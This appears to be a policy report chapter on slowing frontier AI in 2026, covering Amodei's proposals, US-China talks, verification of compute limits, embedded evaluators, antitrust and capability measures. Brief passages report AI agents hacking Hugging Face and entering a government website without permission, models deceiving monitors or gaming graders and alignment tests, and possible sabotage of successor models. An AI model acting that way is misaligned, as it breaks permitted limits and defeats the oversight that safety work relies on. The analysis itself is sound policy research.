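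The fourth principle is the most concrete. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic voluntarily adopted one of 14 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, a delay that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts at six weeks or more. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the company was ruining its prospects. They may even have realized, as DuPont's managers did in 1986, that a limit costs a company much less once it binds everyone.

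Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him about state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

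### Voters, polls and briefings

Some members of Congress want much more than Amodei does. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing products. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

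The Democrats won both houses by wide margins that month and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, but the candidates had campaigned mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few contests but found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, which may matter more to a politician choosing a side. A new member who won on electricity prices has a much stronger mandate to regulate data centres than to slow research.

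Opinion polls show more support for a slowdown, although the answers depend on the question. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules. The question combined safety with data security, which is popular on its own, and did not cover whether people would accept losing ground to China.

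The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults later in 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines two answers, so support for each was lower. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026. They are good evidence that a president could slow AI without angering most voters, but they don't show that many voters would punish one who refused.

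Briefing politicians directly may change more minds than polls do. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers between late 2024 and May 2025 and found that very few were up to date on the risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a good result for a small organisation, though lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more open to the message than most. Backbenchers also risk little by signing, while ministers have to answer for lost investment. The British government had promised a binding law in 2024 but had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

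### The case against a slowdown

Sacks and Huang have commercial or political reasons to oppose a slowdown, but the argument about China does not depend on their motives. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies narrow the gap, much as European producers gained when the United States alone banned CFC sprays. As an invented example, suppose American companies lead by nine months and finish two much stronger models a year. If a 90-day wait for each one stopped all their progress, they would lose about six months of their lead every year and have none left after eighteen months.

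The real loss would be smaller, because the wait would only keep the newest model out of AI research while staff and older models carried on. But Amodei cannot use this reply without conceding that the slowdown would also be smaller. His main answer is to combine limits at home with stricter export controls, an end to Chinese companies' remote access to American data centres, and better protection against theft and copying. This could work in principle, but it relies on a policy that the government reversed more than once in 2025 and 2026, and nobody can measure that policy's effect in months. Huang, whose company sells the chips, has disagreed with Amodei over China all year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

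The economic argument against a slowdown is strongest in Amodei's own words. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved. He has written that his own father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. A great deal of money is also at stake. By the end of September, Anthropic was describing a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, in a prospectus that also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A slowdown that frightened investors could hurt many people who own no AI shares. Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast, which is plausible for the modest limits he proposes but less so for a ban.

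Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). This charge fits some of the five principles better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a large company relatively little, so they can protect it from newcomers, although the FRONTIER Act's lighter duties for small developers are meant to avoid this. A speed limit at the frontier, by contrast, holds back the leader and lets its followers catch up. The leader might still welcome such a limit if it feared that a richer rival such as Google would soon outspend it.

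Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks that a company should not set the pace, even if its leaders are sincere. He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public that autumn. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

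Amodei conceded most of this in the November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one defecting company could endanger the public. Karpf's criticism is therefore a better argument against the White House accord than against a law. It also gives officials a reason to get their own experts rather than let Anthropic write the details, as the October draft illustrates.

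Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but share the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that the slower pace of human institutions will determine AI's effects. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They most want institutional reform and a society resilient to attacks and accidents, and they consider such resilience the most neglected defence.

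That programme has an advantage over a slowdown, since better computer security and faster vaccine production help even if China refuses every limit. They would also be useful if the danger turned out to be smaller than Amodei thinks. But hospitals and water companies take years to replace old software, and agents have already hacked Hugging Face. If defences take longer to build than new models, anyone who wants resilience also has a reason to want a somewhat slower frontier. The two policies are largely compatible, though they compete for politicians' attention.

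### The six questions

| Question | The voluntary accord, September 2026 | The law that Amodei outlined, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Company staff and executives asked for a slowdown, and the White House offered self-policing | The head of a leading company, while some lawmakers wanted a ban |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | Yes, and it wanted to stay there | Yes, but it feared that strict rules would let China pass |
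| What did it think the technology was worth? | More than the Industrial Revolution, in Trump's view | The same |
| Could compliance be checked? | Only by auditors who report to the company's own board | At home, by government testers and embedded evaluators |
| Who bore the cost? | The companies, and not much | Leading developers, and perhaps patients and investors |
| What happened afterwards? | Development continued, and Anthropic briefly delayed one model by choice | Congress had passed no such law by early December |

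Trump can veto any bill Congress passes before January 2029. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever Congress passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes, so many Republicans would have to break with the president. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some may, because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

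Republicans would find it easiest to support the part of Amodei's programme that restricts China. He backs three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and in January a House committee voted almost unanimously for stricter chip licensing. No limit on American developers has had nearly as much support.

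## Talks between the United States and China, and how a limit on AI could be checked

The strongest objection to the United States slowing down while it is ahead is that China would not stop. If an American limit outlasted the American lead, Chinese developers would build the most powerful systems, perhaps with fewer precautions. In *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Gonzalez (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Anyone who wants a slowdown longer than the lead has to show that China might accept a limit too, and that somebody could check it.

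### The size of the lead

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. These comparisons cover only released models, and American companies also have stronger unreleased ones, so the real lead may be longer.

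The American lead is larger in chips than in models. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending the government's chip policy at the time, but few experts doubt that the gap is large. Chinese developers stay closer in models partly because they rent or smuggle American chips and learn from American models. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, Malay Mail (2026) reported.

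Without China's agreement, a seven-month lead would let the United States carry out Amodei's more modest proposals for a while, but not the ten-year plan in *AI 2040*.

### What the two governments agreed to

The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which went badly. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. But that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

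Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results of the visit, with AI as item seven. The two countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

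The incident channel could be useful. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. If an American agent did that to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes the same danger. But a week after Bessent promoted the channel in a speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

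Bessent had told his audience to expect the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the meeting differently. Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention a military agreement, and reported only that Xi wanted more coordination on safety risks and AI that "always remains under human control". The leaders may well have made such an agreement, but unless they wrote it down, neither government can easily hold the other to it.

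None of these statements limits how fast either country develops AI. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether China would slow down

Chinese President Xi Jinping has publicly asked for more cooperation on AI safety than President Trump has. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported a similar contrast in November.

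This is weak evidence that China would accept a real limit, because a country that is behind has an interest in restraining the one ahead. The Soviet Union proposed banning atomic bombs in 1946, when it had none. Xi has also asked only for human control and communication, which a government can support while its companies train models as fast as they can.

Suspicion is another obstacle. Before the September summit, Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At the 2024 talks, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway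 AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

Some leading Chinese scientists take the danger more seriously. Andrew Yao, the country's best-known computer scientist, met Western researchers in Beijing in March 2024 and signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In October 2025 he also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. An essay from Tsinghua CISS says the heads of AI companies in both countries increasingly agree that safety is important. Such people could give Xi advice he trusts more than Washington's, but, like Bohr with Roosevelt, they don't decide policy.

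Nobody knows whether China would slow down, because the United States has not publicly offered a limit that would bind both countries. An offer would probably need to include something China wants. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, argues in the same article that Anthropic's approach of combining tighter controls with safety talks will make the talks harder. The extra chips would help China catch up if the deal failed, but inspectors could track chips sold openly under an agreement much more easily than smuggled ones.

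### Five ways to check a limit

A limit on training usually caps the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. That number depends on how many chips the developer has, how fast they run in practice and how long they run. Inspectors can't measure the total from outside, so they would have to combine several checks.

**Counting and locating chips.** Most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could enter each new chip in a register and later check that it is still in its data centre. They would only need to check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. These checks would catch an owner who moves registered chips to a secret site, but not one who uses smuggled chips or has an undeclared factory. Governments could start registering new chips within months,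 but tracing the ones already sold would take much longer.

**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors can see how many chips a site has and whether fast cables connect them, as large training runs require. They need the developer's records to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could rerun short stretches and check whether the results matched the records. This would catch a forbidden run at a declared site but not at a secret one, and companies would worry about inspectors stealing their models. Visits could begin soon, but rerunning training needs more development before rival governments could rely on it.

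One way to check a limit on AI is to monitor power use. The largest data centres use hundreds of megawatts, and their cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Electricity records can add detail if the host government shares them. Power monitoring is ready now and good at finding huge sites, but it can easily miss a small one or mistake it for a factory. It also cannot reliably distinguish training a model from serving customers.

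**Reports from the chips.** A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia developed optional location software late in 2025. Such software could reveal that a new chip had gone to the wrong country, but older chips lack the feature and an owner might disable it. Chips that securely report what they are computing would be more useful, but they are further from being ready. China may also refuse them, since its regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20 chip.

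**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Inspectors can question engineers privately, and governments can protect or reward people who report violations. Of the five checks, only this one could reveal a secret project or a forbidden line of research that uses no unusual hardware. Companies could allow interviews almost immediately. But engineers in authoritarian countries take a great risk by talking, and engineers who don't know about a violation can't reveal it.

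### A hidden cluster in numbers

Suppose a government secretly wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure California's law uses to define a frontier model, and wants to finish in six months. Suppose also that:

- it uses Nvidia H100 chips, which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second;
- they achieve 40% of that speed and run for 182 days without a break;
- each chip costs $30,000 and, with its share of servers and cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts.

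Each H100 chip would then perform about 6.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the government would need roughly 16,000 of them. They would cost about $480 million and use 22 megawatts, about as much as 18,000 American homes. With newer chips, it would need fewer than half as many. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 160 H100s would be enough, costing under $5 million and using about as much power as 180 homes.

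| Check | 16,000 chips | 160 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Likely to notice if they came from registered stock | Might notice, but could put the gap down to error |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Would miss it without a tip | Would miss it without a tip |
| Monitoring power | Might notice, but the site could pass for a factory | Would almost certainly miss it |
| Reports from chips | Would notice only if the chips had the feature and it still worked | The same |
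| Interviews and whistleblowers | A fair chance, because many people would know | A poor chance |

Using smuggled chips is the easiest way to evade the register. By the middle estimate, smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, almost nine times as many as the larger cluster needs.

The odds of a leak depend on how many people know. If 200 people know about a cluster and each has a 0.5% chance of telling a foreign government during the six months, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With 20 people it is about 10%. The 0.5% figure is invented and may be much too high for a closed country. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and its most important defector did not arrive until 1989.

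But a secret run that only reaches the limit gives a country no more than it could have trained openly. To exceed a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> tenfold in six months, it would need 160,000 of these chips and more than 220 megawatts, which satellites would have a good chance of spotting. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the cluster of 16,000 chips would exceed it a hundredfold. A stricter limit therefore prevents more of the dangerous training but is much harder to check. The Joint Chiefs could tolerate a few hidden Soviet tests in 1963 because such tests would change little, but a secret training run a hundred times over the limit might change a lot.

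### Why better algorithms weaken a limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. More recent estimates of the saving are higher. At a threefold saving, a model that needs 16,000 chips today would need about 200 after four years. Satellites might notice a cluster of 16,000 chips, but 200 would fit in an office building.

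This has already made a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> too loose, because in 2026 developers can reach the frontier with less computation. Governments could lower the limit each year, but it would eventually cover computers that ordinary businesses use. They could also restrict research on algorithms, but that research leaves far fewer physical traces than a large data centre. A slowdown would itself slow that research a little, since researchers need many chips to test new ideas. A cap on training also misses the gains from giving a finished model more computing power to work on each problem.

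### A complete agreement on paper

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was one of the first attempts to write limits on AI into a full text. It borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote a more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes strict terms for a coalition led by the United States and China, which would stop dangerous advances while people kept using today's safe AI.

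- Members ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>.
- Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site where inspectors can watch it.
- Members track the production of new AI chips.
- They outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- They can demand inspections of suspicious sites and take increasingly forceful action against anyone who tries to build superintelligence anyway.

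At the speed in the earlier example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The 16-chip figure therefore makes sense, because owners of smaller clusters can do little harm quickly. The research ban deals with better algorithms, which a computing limit alone would not address.

Governments would also find the research ban the hardest part to accept. Inspectors would have to judge what scientists were thinking about, and American courts might strike down parts of the ban as limits on free speech. Useful work on making AI cheaper would often count as dangerous, because cheaper training is easier to hide. A government could also hide a small research team more easily than a data centre.

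The training limit would also require sacrifices. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so developers could not repeat even that run. Companies could go on selling existing models, but a government that expects AI to bring military power would give up most of what it hopes for. The agreement would have no fixed end date and would last until development could proceed safely. *AI 2040* doubts that this kind of open-ended deal would hold. Using force against violators would bring back the danger of a war over a false alarm.

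Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They answer most of these objections by arguing that a looser deal would not prevent extinction. That is persuasive to someone who shares their estimate of the risk, but neither government has shown any sign of sharing it. A milder agreement with a higher limit would be easier to sign and to check, but it would provide less safety.

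### The six questions

| Question | The talks of 2026 | The agreement MIRI researchers drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for restraint? | Xi, in general terms, while Trump resisted | Researchers at a nonprofit |
| Did the government think it was ahead? | The United States did, and wanted to stay there | The draft asks the leader to stop anyway |
| What did it think the technology was worth? | Enough that "nothing else would matter" if China won | Today's AI is worth keeping, but superintelligence is not worth the risk |
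| Could compliance be checked? | The governments set no limit to check | Fairly well at large sites, poorly for small clusters and research |
| Who bore the cost? | Almost nobody | Mostly AI developers and chip companies |
| What happened afterwards? | The leaders planned a fourth meeting for December | No government has adopted it |

The two governments could start testing checks before they agree on a limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of verifying a treaty that neither country had yet ratified. Similarly, American and Chinese inspectors could each count the chips in one ordinary data centre in the other country. This would not commit either government to slowing down, and both would learn which checks worked when the host had reasons to hide something.

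## How a leading company can work with a government on a slowdown

A leading company can offer a government anything from a private briefing, which commits nobody to act, to ownership of its research. The options in between are government tests, embedded evaluators, conditional promises, supervised agreements with competitors, and legislation. The company can start on the earlier options almost immediately, but they bind it the least and don't bind its rivals at all.

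### Evidence and government tests

A company that catches a model deceiving its monitors can show officials the logs and let their specialists repeat the test. Officials have good reason to ask for the raw material as well as a summary. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research and agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. An official without METR's expertise could easily have missed that.

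Regular figures would help officials more than a single alarming briefing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If every leading company published such figures, and outsiders checked them, a government could see an acceleration coming.

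A warning can also frighten officials into a hasty order, as Anthropic found in June. A company could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on who receives a warning, how quickly they must check it, and what they may do in the meantime.

Government tests give officials firsthand knowledge of AI models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine major models before and after release. The center's staff later found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

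Such tests work well for dangers that arise when the public uses a model, but they come too late to slow the work inside a company. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor while only staff have access to it.

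### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can watch training while it happens. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can study that material and publish a reasoned conclusion instead.

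Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the extent of the redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

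Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto a whole review. Yet *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported no redactions. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access improves an evaluator's judgement, but the public can end up seeing less of the evidence behind it.

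Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
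|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Set areas of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information, and all results on internal-only models |
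| What the evaluators can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of Apollo's deal with OpenAI. But according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

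Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group cannot publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most damaging restriction for a slowdown, because those models are the most likely to be building their successors. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see them. OpenAI's terms have also improved in a year. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved what outside assessors published.

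Evaluators can't stop a training run, and they also lack settled methods. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Nobody has an accepted way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a model can learn to do well on alignment tests without becoming any safer. An evaluator can confirm that a company waited 14 days or used a certain number of chips much more reliably than it can confirm that a model is safe.

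### Promises to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. TIME reported that the new version promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on.

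OpenAI had loosened its own policy in April 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies have still held back work at times, and Cotra notes that each reported slowing some training after the incidents of 2026. But they chose when to do it, and officials have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive.

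A company can also promise to do more if its rivals match it. In 2007, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the 30% target. OpenAI made a more drastic conditional promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified.

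A useful promise to slow down if rivals do the same would name those rivals, state exactly what each must do, and let an outsider decide when they have done it. Otherwise, even companies that sincerely intend to slow down could all keep waiting for each other.

### What competitors may agree

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from deciding on its own to slow down. Competitors can also jointly ask the government for a limit, even one that would make them richer, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961. But if they agree among themselves to train more slowly or delay their models, a court could find that they have illegally restricted competition. The companies could face fines and triple damages, and executives can go to prison for the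 worst violations.

Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 an engineering society argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous engineering. The court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. A 1969 case is closer to a slowdown. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to a slowdown would also be agreeing to hold back research, although they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology.

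On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they base their claim mainly on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other companies publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may lawfully slow down alone, and that companies may jointly ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

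The claim looks weak on the public facts. Executives who praise an essay have not thereby agreed on a date or a limit, and much of what Amodei proposed was a request to government. The suit could still discourage the detailed conversations that a limit would need, since company lawyers would expect their emails to be used as evidence.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or a law. Both are right about some of the work, because a company needs no permission to admit evaluators, publish its safety methods or warn others about a failure, but it can't safely negotiate a shared speed limit without permission. A general exemption looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful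 companies one.

Even a public conditional promise carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a producer of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a rival how the two companies could end a price war. An AI company would be safer making its promise depend on a law or a government standard than on what its competitors do.

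### An agreement under government supervision

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president emergency powers over industry. Section 708 sets out steps for competitors to cooperate legally.

1. The government finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.
2. Officials bring the companies together, chair the meetings and keep records.
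3. The Attorney General consults the head of the Federal Trade Commission and certifies that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do the job.
4. Companies that keep to the agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement that took effect in August 2020 allowed competing manufacturers and distributors to share information about medical supplies and coordinate where they went. That spring, the Justice Department had already told several distributors by letter that it did not intend to challenge their joint work. But such a letter covers only the department's own intentions and would not have stopped a private lawsuit like the one in September.

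FEMA's work with companies during the pandemic is a better precedent for holding talks than for slowing down, because FEMA wanted companies to deliver more masks and medicines, whereas a slowdown would delay a product. The government could argue that AI systems capable of attacking power grids and hospitals threaten national defence, but no court has considered whether that would justify a joint limit on research. The president would also have to want the agreement, and a careless developer could refuse to join.

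### What a legal limit would measure

A law avoids the antitrust problem because each company would be obeying the government rather than bargaining with a competitor. It also binds developers that would never slow down voluntarily. Passing one is politically difficult, and legislators would still have to decide what to measure.

Many existing rules use training compute, which is becoming a less reliable measure of a model's capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than the 10<sup>26</sup> operations specified in California's law.

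He was responding to Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who had proposed measuring perplexity. Before a model learns to act as an assistant, it learns to predict text. For each word, it assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. (Models actually predict tokens, which can be parts of words.)

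Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and each company not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Perplexity captures improvements in algorithms that a compute limit would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for that reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

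Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A company can shift its loss by changing its training or the format of the test. And a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly favour whatever scores well with the grader as reinforcement learning goes on, which gives some support to this last concern.

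oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that show the first problem. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on a general capability index. OpenAI's o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, had a worse loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The companies also calculate loss with their own code, so only their rates of improvement are comparable. An outside evaluator could make the losses themselves comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret set of texts, but the limit would still not account for reinforcement learning.

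Anthropic would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all of these at once, but they would also give companies and regulators more to dispute. Cotra's warning about immature methods applies especially to measuring whether a model can evade monitoring. A first law could use a crude trigger, such as compute or loss, to select models for close examination, and then use the capability tests to decide whether training may continue.

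### Waiting periods

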